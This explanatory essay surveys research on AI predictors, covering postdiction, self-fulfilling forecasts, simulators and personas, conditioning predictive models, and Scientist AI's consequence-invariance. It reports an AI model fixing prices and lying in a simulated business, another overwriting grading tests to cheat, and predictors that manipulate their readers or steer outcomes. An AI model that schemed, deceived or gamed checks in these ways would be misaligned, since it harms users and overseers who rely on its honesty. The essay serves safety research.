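Another approach is to train the predictor only on data it can't influence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls this "postdiction" in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. A language model that guesses the next word of an old article can't change that word, so training doesn't reward self-fulfilling forecasts. The model can still become good at forecasting, because the patterns that help it guess old words also hold for new ones.

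Byrnes adds that the way training adjusts the network matters. Suppose a network happens to use memory in a pattern that disturbs the hardware and falsely lowers its recorded error. Trial and error would keep the pattern because the recorded error fell. Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates how each setting affects the error through the intended steps of the program. This calculation leaves out the hardware fault, so backpropagation is about as likely to drop the pattern as to keep it.

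A record stays fixed only if people don't act on the predictor's guesses while it is learning. Byrnes imagines investors who secretly watch a model's expectations about share prices. When it expects a rise, they buy, and the price rises. When it expects a fall, they do nothing, because they dislike betting against shares. Its forecasts of falls often fail and its forecasts of rises seldom do, so it gradually stops forecasting falls. The model's owners can avoid this by finishing the training before they look at its forecasts, by keeping their actions from affecting its later data, or by including their actions in its data so that it can learn the true cause of the rise.

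In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Byrnes proposed a more ambitious design, a predictor whose model of the world doesn't identify any part of the world as the predictor itself. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might read news stories about an AI project on that supercomputer without concluding that it was the AI in the stories. It couldn't plan to influence anyone through its answers because it wouldn't connect those answers with anything in the world.

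To find a cancer treatment, for example, its users would ask it to search for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years, and then try the treatment described there. After an early success, the most likely scenario for curing Alzheimer's disease might be that scientists in Mexico consult their famous oracle. Byrnes would therefore ask for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to oracles. He acknowledged that a scenario could leave out something vital, such as a plague that ends cancer by killing everyone, and suggested asking about side effects before using any treatment.

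One critic agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe from this kind of scheming, but said nobody knows how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system is one. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training might favour self-knowledge. Byrnes conceded that one of his main examples, an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, didn't clearly qualify.

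He later decided that self-awareness was the wrong thing to rule out. A system can predict its own internal activity without choosing that activity for its effects. The test is whether any step of the calculation happens because of its expected effects outside the program. A calculation without such steps would run in the same way, for the same reasons, in a sealed bunker. The chess engine that searches only through moves passes this test.

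Byrnes is mildly optimistic that training on a fixed record produces a predictor that ignores its effects on the outside world, because considering them wouldn't improve its results in training. But he offers no proof, and he notes that some people who suspect they live in a simulation try to influence whoever runs it, though nothing in their experience rewarded this. He also came to think that prediction alone probably won't produce AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and he is now thinking of a predictor that is part of a larger agent.

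### What past data leave undecided

Training a predictor on a fixed record neither rewards nor penalises manipulation. Rubi and Johannes call this problem underspecification. A predictor that ignores the effects of its forecasts and one that allows for them both fit old records, so the records don't determine which one training produces.

In live use, where people read almost every forecast, the two predictors differ on the company that would earn 6. The predictor that ignores its own influence predicts 6, and the one that allows for it predicts 10.5.

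| Data used for scoring | Error if the predictor ignores its influence | Error if it allows for its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Old records | 0 | 0 |
| Live forecasts that people read | 1.8 | 0 |
| Live forecasts hidden at random | 0 | 4.5 |

Adding more historical data therefore can't determine which predictor training favours. Training on live forecasts that people read favours the predictor that finds self-fulfilling answers. Training on the counterfactual oracle's hidden forecasts favours the one that ignores its influence. That is a real advantage over historical data, and it may make hidden forecasts worth using despite their drawbacks.

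But even hidden forecasts can't show whether a predictor ignores its influence or understands it fully and knows that only hidden answers count. Rubi and Johannes compare the second kind of predictor to a person whose friends ask whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress the friends. Similarly, a predictor could describe a world where nobody reads its forecast while using its answer to affect the real world, if it had a goal there and expected not to be caught in training.

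The choice then depends on which rules training finds most easily. Rubi and Johannes give one reason to hope for a predictor that simply reports its probabilities. Any competent predictor already has to estimate them, whereas working out which report would score best takes extra calculation that doesn't improve its score on old records. Byrnes similarly argues that a model unable to plan in the real world should be simpler than one that can. A critic replied that planning may require little beyond the abilities that good prediction already needs, such as modelling the world and searching among strategies. Rubi and Johannes themselves think that a predictor blind to all its effects is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely.

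*Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* suggests adding training exercises in which a simple AI decision-maker acts on the model's forecasts. This makes manipulation possible, so training can discourage it. The model might learn to avoid manipulation only in these exercises, though the post describes this as a somewhat unnatural lesson.

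## Does a system that predicts agents take on their goals?

People write to persuade, sell, complain and win arguments. Unlike a rain forecaster, a network that predicts their writing well has to predict the effects of those aims. Large language models start out as such networks, trained to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. They can produce pleas, offers and threats, so one might naturally suppose that whatever produces them has the aims they express.

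In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, a writer known as Janus argued against the idea that a system that predicts agents takes on their goals. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier theorists had sorted possible AI systems into agents, oracles and genies (systems that follow orders). Janus thought language models belonged in a fourth category, simulators, and that the people and chatbots in their text were simulated characters, or "simulacra". On this view, a character can have an aim that the simulator lacks, just as a murderer in a novel can have an aim that the novelist lacks.

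### One prompt, two speakers

Suppose a prompt describes a town council meeting about closing an old bridge and stops just before naming the first speaker. The network gives a 60% chance that the next word is "baker" and a 40% chance that it is "engineer". A separate program picks a word at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If it picks "baker", the text will probably continue with the baker talking about lost customers and begging the council to keep the bridge open. If it picks "engineer", the engineer will probably talk about rusted cables and demand that the council close the bridge.

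The same network, with the same settings, produces both speeches. Each speech contains arguments suited to swaying the council because bakers and engineers argue that way. If the network had the goal of keeping the bridge open, it might raise the baker's chances above 60% whenever councillors were going to read the output, or make the engineer less convincing than real engineers are. Like the umbrella network's exaggerated forecasts, either distortion would be evidence of a goal beyond accurate prediction. A persuasive speech would not be, because an accurate predictor would produce one too.

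A single text can also contain conflicting aims. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story completed by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained only to predict text. Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, the network has to keep track of what both characters want, but this doesn't give it a preference about who gets the job.

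*Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts that a predictor can be steered towards characters with many different aims, but doubts that a capable model represents only one author at a time. The engineer's words depend on the bridge, the river and the council's budget, so the model must represent these to some extent too. The word "simulator" can mislead, because the network needn't work through events in the town step by step. It can use any shortcut that gives accurate probabilities for the next word.

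### When someone acts on the words

The bridge speeches are harmless because nobody acts on them. Suppose a company writes a prompt about a ruthless negotiator and connects the output to an email account, a telephone line and a bank account, so that a program carries out whatever the negotiator decides in the text. If suppliers stop answering emails, the likely continuation is that the negotiator telephones them. The whole system adapts to what works, so it meets Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, even if the network inside it only returns odds for the next word. The effect on the suppliers is the same whether or not the network itself has the negotiator's goal.

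Marks and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise profits in a simulated business, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The case shows that a model can carry out a goal given in its instructions by means its developers wouldn't want. It doesn't show what a pure predictor would do, because that model had a lot of training beyond text prediction.

A simulated character may also react to being simulated. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a hypothetical company that makes decisions by having a model continue an interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might realise from the questions that his answers are being used to run a company, and conclude that he is in a simulation. Whether or not such a character could be sentient, an accurate prediction of a person in that position might include attempts to influence whoever reads the output.

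### Training one character into place

A network trained only on text changes character whenever the prompt changes, but commercial assistants are much steadier. Their developers present each request as part of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and then use post-training, a further stage that makes helpful replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the Assistant before this stage as "pure roleplay". *Taming Simulators* (2023) notes that agents may emerge from predictive models by accident, as simulated characters, or because developers deliberately create them with reinforcement learning.

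Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mainly selects and refines one character from the many that the network can already produce. In one example, they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They think it very unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI takeover, so they are an obvious way for a network to complete a sentence about an AI's secret goal.

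The same idea helps to explain why models began to express a desire to harm people after researchers trained them to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues suggest that inserting security flaws without being asked is evidence of a malicious character, whereas doing so on request is evidence of an obedient one. Training on the code therefore makes the Assistant more like whichever character would have written it.

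Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Anthropic compared how three models represent different characters, and found that the largest difference between characters was how much each resembled an assistant. Consultants and analysts were among the most similar to an assistant, and ghosts and hermits among the least. According to Marks and colleagues, this scale of resemblance already exists in versions of the models without post-training. They warn that features which networks reuse from earlier training may be the easiest to interpret, which would make this kind of evidence look stronger than it is.

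Whether the system has goals besides the Assistant's is still an open question. Marks and colleagues contrast two pictures. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no purposes of its own. In the other, it is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask, for reasons nobody understands. They are unsure how complete their account is. Even if the operating-system picture is right, the network is no longer neutral between characters. If post-training has fixed a harmful character in place, that character will persist when the user changes the subject.

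### What acting does to prediction

Post-training also affects how well a model predicts. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared two purely predictive models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes replies that people prefer more likely. They tested next-token prediction on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and news stories published after the models came out. The further-trained versions consistently predicted worse, even on conversations with chat assistants, which closely resemble what those versions were trained to produce.

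The researchers then trained both kinds of model on text from each collection to see whether the lost ability would return. The predictive models generally continued to perform better. The knowledge was therefore at least not easy to recover, though this doesn't prove that it had gone.

The further-trained models predicted their own text very well, giving their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 as they wrote, compared with well below 0.7 for the predictive models. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common run of ten tokens for a prompt appeared in 60 of the further-trained model's 100 answers. Long stretches of wording recurred in the same order, like the headings of an outline, with more varied text between them.

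Li and colleagues think there may be a fundamental conflict between predicting and acting. To write a long, coherent answer or carry out any long plan, a system has to rely on what it will do later, so it gains by making its own behaviour predictable. A predictor of other people's text, however, has to preserve all the uncertainty about what they might write. They argue that a model of fixed size must therefore give up some of one ability to gain the other, and suggest using separate models for the two tasks. Their experiments covered only two families of models and one way of training them to act, so the conflict may be milder for other methods.

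Post-training could change what the odds mean in the council meeting example. A predictive model's 60% for the baker is an estimate of how such texts continue. If the people who rated the answers preferred engineers, post-training might raise the engineer's chance to 98%. That figure would describe what the model will write, but it would be a very poor forecast of who speaks first at council meetings. Someone who wants a disinterested predictor therefore can't assume that a good assistant still contains one.

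### Getting work done by describing a situation

If the prompt determines which characters appear, users could write prompts that trustworthy and capable people would be likely to complete. This is the main proposal of *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Conditioning a model means getting its predictions assuming a given observation is true. The paper compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the process by which events lead people to write, the writing reaches the internet, and developers collect it as training data. A prompt is a partial view through this camera, and the model estimates the rest.

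Such predictions can draw on events the prompt doesn't mention. If the prompt shows researchers starting a project and then the title page of their report a year later, a good continuation has to reflect what they probably learned in between. A user might therefore get a year's worth of research without waiting a year. The proposal's main example is AI safety research, though the method could apply to other difficult work.

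Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's output. The researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the alignment problem is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The model said there was no single solution, which is how most documents with that title would continue. When the researchers presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model said the report contained a full solution. The new prompt had changed the kind of document the model was predicting, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the result was the model's best attempt at a solution.

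Predicting a document also differs from reporting the truth, since an accurate prediction of a mistaken report repeats its mistakes. The Scientist AI proposal includes a step called contextualisation, which is meant to separate the two by rewriting training text to distinguish "someone said X" from "X is true".

It is also difficult to get a model to predict genuine documents from the future. When the researchers tested a version of GPT-3.5 on newspaper articles, it often classified those dated after 2022 as fake, even if it had classified the same articles as genuine when they had earlier dates. A prompt for a research paper from 2050 may therefore produce what someone today would write while pretending it was 2050. The researchers suggest labelling all training text with its true date and web address, so that a user can specify a future date in a format that the model has learned to associate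 with genuine documents.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

Asking for exceptionally good work creates the proposal's central danger. In 1990 an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from outstanding human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. As AI improves, the same becomes true of other kinds of work. If a user asks for a brilliant safety paper, the model may predict what an advanced AI would write, and that AI's goals might include manipulating its readers.

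The researchers saw a mild sign of this in GPT-3.5. Given the title "The future of AI", it wrote an article that ended with a statement that an AI had written it. When they instead asked for the author's name at the top of the article, the model gave a human name. Post-training may have made this version more likely to describe itself as an AI, so the example is only suggestive.

A calculation shows why ambitious requests are riskier. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a malicious, highly capable AI already exists in secret. Such an AI would want to influence people who use predictors, so assume it would make any document they ask about appear. The document could also appear because people write it. The last column is calculated from invented probabilities using Bayes' rule.

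| Request | Chance that people would produce it | Chance that the AI is behind it, if it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A routine paper | 50% | 0.2% |
| A notable advance | 1% | 9% |
| A major breakthrough | 0.1% | 50% |
| A complete solution within a month | 0.001% | 99% |

For this to happen, the model only has to give some probability to a malicious AI existing and have some idea of what it might write. It doesn't need to have a goal of its own, be superintelligent, or have seen any text by such an AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares the model to a person who is trying hard to do exactly what a malicious superintelligence would do. It would be unwise to trust that person's advice, even though the person has only human abilities.

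Predicting what future AI systems would write is most dangerous when people most need help. The predictions are probably safe if those systems are likely to be safe, but if the systems are likely to be dangerous, an accurate predictor will give dangerous answers. Unless users can prevent this, the method works only where things would have turned out well anyway.

### Keeping the AI author out

The most direct remedy is to describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely. A prompt might include news reports that a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories, or that a nuclear war has set civilisation back but left some safety researchers able to keep working. This makes it less likely that someone builds a dangerous AI later in the story. It doesn't reduce the chance that such an AI already exists, since that AI could have faked the reports. In the table's example, this chance is 1 in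 1,000. No story about the future can remove it, and a very unlikely story increases it.

Developers could lower that starting chance by training the model only on older text, from a time when a secret superintelligence was less plausible. They would lose recent data, and users could ask only about a limited period. If the developers include recent text and users then ask about an alternative past, the prompt will contradict the training data. The model may then treat the prompt as fiction, or as evidence that someone has tampered with the record.

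Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. The filter would have to be nearly perfect, because the model would learn from even a few AI-written documents that such authors appear. A sufficiently capable AI could still get people to write text that served its goals, and that text would pass the filter.

Instead of excluding AI, the prompt could describe a world where developers have built it safely, for instance with more cooperation between companies and more testing than in the real world. But whoever writes the prompt has to know which methods are safe. If the model gives the methods described very little chance of working, the description may only make it more likely to predict that the supposed success is a mistake or a deception.

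Users could also divide a large problem into modest pieces and ask about each separately, so that no single request is too unlikely. They couldn't feed the answers back in to build on them, because a prompt in which a year's research has appeared overnight is itself very suspicious. The risk also grows with the number of requests. If each has an independent 1% chance of returning a malicious AI's text, a hundred requests will return one such text on average. The total risk is smaller if the requests are so similar that either all or none would involve such an AI.

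Even restricting the output to proofs that a computer can check would help only with work that takes this form, and the researchers expect that people who read the proofs might still be vulnerable. Their last suggestion is that users request only what people could plausibly produce, and stop making requests more ambitious once the answers stop improving. The researchers hope that careful prompts can extend the safe range from what an average person could do to what the best imaginable group of people could do. They don't expect conditioning to be safe beyond that point, because the model would then almost certainly be predicting an AI.

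Self-fulfilling forecasts impose a stricter condition. The researchers conclude that the described world probably has to contain no powerful AI. Limiting it to benevolent AI isn't enough, because other predictors might anticipate the model's answer and people might act on those predictions.

### Experiments with text about AI

A model that plays an AI assistant gets much of its idea of how AI behaves from what people have written about AI. Two sets of experiments changed the writing about AI in the training data and measured the effect.

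In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported preliminary work on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated two sets of documents, one describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other saying it never does so. Neither set included examples of the behaviour. They continued the training of several purely predictive models on one set or the other, then gave the models tasks that offered an opportunity to cheat, along with a few examples of honest work. The table gives results for the two most capable models.

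| Measure | Before | After text saying Claude cheats | After text saying Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Cheating, Haiku model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku model | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Descriptions alone were therefore enough to change behaviour. The text about an honest Claude reduced cheating but made the models reason about reward more often, perhaps because some of it explained that following the user's wishes is the best way to earn reward. However, one smaller model didn't cheat more after training on the documents about cheating, and another didn't cheat less after training on those about honesty. The training also used about 150 million tokens on cheating and 92 million on honesty, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a few stray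 articles.

Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects. Before it, the Haiku model trained on text about cheating tried to overwrite the test that graded its code in 0.09% of attempts, against 0.02% for the ordinary model. Afterwards the rate was zero or close to it. But some influence could remain hidden. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that rarely reasoned about reward after post-training and trained them further with reinforcement learning in a simple setting that encouraged cheating. All of them cheated more, but those that had been trained on text about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others. What a model learns while predicting text may therefore affect which goals later training brings out.

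Tice and colleagues (2026) made models much less likely to choose misaligned actions by adding text about well-behaved AI from the start of training. For each of 2,671 test scenarios, they generated about 2,800 such documents, in which an AI faced a similar choice.

The timing and order of training affected behaviour in ways that nobody can yet fully explain. After post-training, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI throughout its predictive training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. A model given only about a tenth as much of this text, at the end of predictive training, chose it 15.2% of the time. More surprisingly, the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI throughout behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned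 to represent. They trained each version only once and tested it on choices between two written options, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models that take real actions.

The most effective method in the experiment also conflicts with one of the remedies for conditioning. Other language models wrote the experiment's nearly 15 million documents, and training on so much AI-written text makes a model more likely to predict an AI author. A developer might add such documents to get a well-behaved AI character, but might have to exclude them to get a reliable predictor of human researchers.

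## How would Scientist AI be trained to have no stake in outcomes?

A model trained on ordinary text predicts what people would write, so users who want the truth have to find a prompt that a truthful author would be likely to complete. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, which is supposed to make such prompts unnecessary. The system's core is a Predictor that takes a statement in plain language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

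To see how the design works, suppose a drug company's press release says, "Our new drug slows lung scarring."

### From a press release to a training record

The first stage, contextualisation, rewrites each piece of source text as a statement that someone made a claim, which is true even if the claim itself is false. For example, a training record might read "The company stated in a press release in March 2025 that its new drug slows lung scarring". Bengio and colleagues call this a communication act. The record includes the source and date, which lets the Predictor learn how reliable different sources are.

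The other kind of record, a factual observation, has no speaker. The designers reserve it for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. Readings of patients' lung capacity might qualify, but a research team's conclusion that the drug works would not. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk by Bengio (2025), classes even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. Text that is neither true nor false can also be recorded as a communication act. "Hello!" makes no claim, but it is true or false that a certain person said it.

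Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the benefit by imagining an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on this text would learn to say the same, whereas a Predictor trained on contextualised records of it would only learn more about the people who make the claim.

All this depends on sorting the records correctly. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm. They treat records as communication acts by default and expect errors to be rare. The serious error is to record a claim as a factual observation, because the Predictor will then treat it as certain. The boundary can be hard to draw, because if an employee of the drug company typed in the lung readings, for example, the readings are arguably claims too.

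### The hidden question of whether the claim is true

A doctor wants to know whether the drug works, but the records show only that the company claimed it does. Nobody has directly observed whether it works, so the design treats "the new drug slows lung scarring" as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that may explain what people did observe. The company might have made its claim because the drug works, or because it needed to raise money. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the training procedure has to include "X is true" as one possible explanation.

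To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the drug has a 20% chance of working before any evidence comes in. The company would issue its press release with 90% probability if the drug works and 60% if it doesn't. An independent team would report success with 80% probability if the drug works and 10% if it doesn't. If the company and the team reach their conclusions separately, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

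| Evidence | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Press release only | 27% |
| Independent report only | 67% |
| Both | 75% |

The press release adds little because the company would probably have issued it anyway. A thousand websites that merely copied it would add nothing.

The probability after such an update is the posterior, and the Predictor's target is the posterior for every question in an enormous set of true-or-false statements. In symbols, the target is

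P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

where y is the statement in question, x is any context the user supplies, D_n is the set of n training records and P₀ is the prior. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others. Like the universal prior, it might give more weight to shorter programs.

Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so the network's answers can't be checked against it. Training instead has to remove inconsistencies among the network's probabilities and between those probabilities and the records. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when the network matches the posterior on every question, but they leave the formula open. More computing power should bring the network closer to the posterior, but it can't correct the posterior itself, which will be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

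### The Explainer

A network that has to answer in a single step may miss a connection that a chain of reasoning would reveal. The design therefore includes a second model, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might bear on the question. For the lung drug, it might propose "the drug blocks an enzyme that causes scarring". Suppose the Predictor gives this statement a 60% chance of being true. It estimates that the drug has a 95% chance of working if the statement is true and a 45% chance if it is false. The combined answer is

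0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75

When there are many statements, the system approximates this sum by repeatedly drawing true or false values for them and averaging the results. It can show the user the statements along with the answer.

One worry in the debate about whether predictors need goals was that something has to choose what to think about. In Scientist AI, the Explainer makes that choice and the Predictor evaluates the result. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the Predictor has to be neutral. They compare the arrangement to mathematical proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy checker can use advice from a powerful but untrusted source.

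The argument works if the Predictor's probabilities are consistent, because the total is then the same whichever statement is used to split the question into cases. Even if the Explainer proposed "the company's chief executive owns a dog", the answer would still be 75%. But a real network's probabilities will be somewhat inconsistent, and an Explainer with its own aim could keep proposing statements on which the Predictor errs in a direction that serves that aim. Training against inconsistency reduces the scope for this but doesn't eliminate it.

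### Training without regard to consequences

A predictor trained to make honest predictions could still develop a preference for certain outcomes during training. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who could forecast the result accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

Consequence-invariance requires that training must never favour a predictor because of what releasing its predictions would cause. The training records therefore stay fixed throughout a run, and users' approval doesn't affect training. The developers also can't save several versions of the network, release their forecasts and keep the version whose forecasts turn out best, as the concert promoter did with the forecasters.

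The ban covers anticipated effects as well as real ones. In his talk, Bengio warned against training a predictor to reduce its errors after release, because it could then lower those errors by giving biased answers that lead engineers to provide it with more computing power. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its answers, as long as those forecasts don't affect how training scores it.

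Developers may record what happened after a release and use it as ordinary data in a later training run. This can create a slower feedback loop across runs, like the repeated retraining that moved the bank-run forecaster towards one outcome or another. Including the earlier Predictor's published figures in the records should help, as it would in Byrnes's example of the investors, but the formal argument covers only a single run.

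### Swapping equally likely futures

Bengio and colleagues also give consequence-invariance a mathematical definition. Suppose that after training, a fair coin will decide whether North Hospital or South Hospital gets the lung drug first. Now exchange every possible future in which the coin lands heads with the corresponding one in which it lands tails, along with everything that follows from the toss. The past stays the same, and the prior gives the exchanged futures equal probability. If σ stands for any such swap, a predictor Q is consequence-invariant when

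Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every swap and every pair of questions it can answer. Such a predictor has to give each hospital a 50% chance of going first. A training objective is invariant if it scores a predictor and its swapped version equally. An objective that rewarded predictions for helping North go first would fail this test.

The posterior always passes the invariance test because it depends only on the records and the prior's probabilities, and a swap changes neither. The records are in the past, and a swap by definition leaves the prior's probabilities unchanged. A predictor that answers 50% to every question also passes, so invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy.

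A partly trained network will usually fail because its errors are lopsided, so it might give North 53%. The design therefore requires the training process to be invariant, not the network at every moment. If an update has a certain chance of moving 53% for North to 51%, it must have the same chance of moving 53% for South to 51%. Training may then leave errors, but it has no built-in tendency to favour one hospital.

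This neutrality is relative to the prior. If past events already guarantee that North will go first, no swap can change that, and the definition does not apply. Bengio and colleagues add that the property is hard to test from a system's answers, and that its exact relation to the plain-language ban still needs to be worked out.

### A walk that follows its own forecast

The main example is a random walk. A counter starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each step, the Predictor publishes the chance that the counter will move right. Publishing any figure between 25% and 75% makes it the true chance, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor that preferred a particular destination could steer the counter there without publishing a false figure.

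Left and right are mirror images here, so the prior treats a future and its reflection as equally likely. An invariant predictor must publish the same chance for a step to the right at any position as for a step to the left at the mirror-image position. The table shows what two predictors with destinations would publish.

| Position | Chance of a step right, steering towards 3 | Chance of a step right, steering towards 0 |
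|---|---|---|
| −4 | 75% | 75% |
| −1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |

The predictor that steers towards 3 breaks the rule. It publishes 75% at position 1, so the rule would require it to publish 25% at −1, which would push the counter away from 3. An invariant predictor can push the counter towards 3 on the right of zero only if it pushes equally hard towards −3 on the left. It could therefore keep a counter that starts near 3 there for a while, but it couldn't bring the counter to 3 from every starting point.

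The swap leaves zero in place, so the predictor that steers towards zero satisfies the rule. After 100 steps, its counter will be at exactly zero about 67% of the time, compared with 8% if every forecast is 50%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition does not protect against steering towards any target that the swap leaves in place.

The limit matters because steering towards zero also makes the counter easier to predict. Away from zero, the expected log loss is 0.56 per step, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. Passing the mirror test therefore doesn't rule out a preference for a more predictable world, which was the main danger with forecasters that seek good scores. The design has to rely on the ban on scoring released forecasts to prevent that preference.

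In a second version, the counter moves around a circle, and a random draw after the Predictor's release sets its starting position. Any position can then be swapped with any other, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards a particular one. The definition's protection therefore depends on how many suitable swaps exist and whether the Predictor's questions can express them. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this. Outside such examples, it is often unclear what the mirror image would be. For example, a future in which the drug company prospers has no obvious counterpart that is equally likely and differs only in who benefits.

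### When an answer changes the outcome

People will act on some of the Predictor's answers, so it needs a way to reason about the effects of those answers. Suppose a doctor learns that a well-informed predictor has published a 90% chance that the lung drug works, which is evidence about the drug. If someone instead sets the published figure to 90% by hand, it provides no such evidence, though it may still lead doctors to prescribe the drug. The design treats every release as an intervention, like the figure set by hand. Setting the figure can change the Predictor's probabilities for future events but not for past ones.

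Before releasing anything, the system can then ask what would happen if it published each possible figure. Suppose the question is whether pharmacies will run short of the drug this winter. A figure q is a fixed point if

q = Q(shortage | the system publishes q)

The scaffold, a program around the Predictor that selects what to release, searches for such a figure. In the first concert example, it would publish 50%, even though that forecast has a poor expected score.

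Patients might stock up if they expect a shortage, so forecasts of 10% and 70% could both be fixed points, meaning that either would be accurate once published. Whoever chooses between them largely decides whether the pharmacies run out. Bengio and colleagues assign this choice to the scaffold rather than the Predictor, and the scaffold has to follow explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to publish the forecast that leads to less predicted harm, which here is 10%. Another part of the scaffold, the guardrail, withholds answers that would add too much risk.

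Earlier in 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested that the choice could instead ignore consequences, for example by picking the most uncertain forecast. That rule would select 70%, which is closer to an even chance, and would make a shortage likely. Full neutrality can therefore cause avoidable harm, and the later design allows a preference about outcomes if people write it down outside the Predictor. If no fixed point exists, as in the Covid-19 example, the scaffold may publish the figure that comes closest to being one.

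All of this requires accurate answers about releases that never happen. If the system always publishes 10%, no record will show what would have happened if it had published 70%. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases to the training data in which forecasts affect outcomes. They also assume that the causal laws behind future events also governed past ones, so the Predictor can reuse what it has learned.

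### Does "true" come to mean true?

The Predictor has to model the goal-directed and deceptive patterns in human writing to explain why people wrote what they did, so LawZero's claim that it never learns to imitate them is too strong. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could in principle recover an ordinary language model's next-word predictions from a good Predictor. Bengio also told a questioner that asking the Predictor what somebody would say gets the same kind of answer as a language model gives. The safeguard is that users can instead ask what is true. Its value depends on how the Predictor has learned to interpret that form of question.

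Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 as "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a system to report what it has inferred about things nobody can observe directly. Suppose most doctors come to believe the lung drug works because of a flawed early trial. The Predictor might associate the statement "the drug works" with whether the drug actually works, or with whether informed people accept that it does. The second would explain the textbooks, articles and prescriptions at least as well as the first.

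Bengio and colleagues expect the model to learn the factual meaning. They argue that people's beliefs usually have causes in the world, so a single fact can explain many separate claims by different people in different languages. Using the same words for a fact and for claims about it is also the most compact way to represent the data, and a hidden second meaning would take extra information to specify. These are good reasons to expect the model to learn something more general than a memorised list of claims, but weaker reasons to expect it to learn truth instead of consensus, because a consensus also explains many claims at once and a good predictor of people has to represent it anyway.

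Measurements can separate what is true from what people say or believe. If patients who take the drug lose lung capacity as fast as other patients, the drug doesn't work, even if doctors believe it does. The factual meaning is therefore most secure in subjects with plenty of direct measurements, and less secure for questions about people's motives, where nearly all the evidence is what somebody said.

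Bengio and colleagues treat the factual meaning as an assumption that needs testing. They suggest checking whether the answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether they differ as they should between "X is true" and "someone said X". But a predictor that reports informed opinion could pass all these checks. A harder test would use questions that informed opinion got wrong, with the later measurements that revealed the error kept out of the training data. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of latent variables would drift. He proposed checking it against the way a normal language model uses the words. Since such a model learns from what people write, this check could detect an eccentric meaning but would probably miss a shift from what is true to what most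 people believe.

Bengio argues for a weaker guarantee and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Under this guarantee, the system may fail to reveal something it has worked out, but it doesn't confidently assert a falsehood. Someone using the system to judge whether an action is safe could then treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. The guarantee applies most directly to statements that the data settle. Most forecasts are not of this kind, but a forecast can be turned into a statement about its probability, which is. For example, whether the lung drug will help a given patient is uncertain, but "the posterior probability that it will help is between 70% and 80%" is true or false, given the prior and the records.

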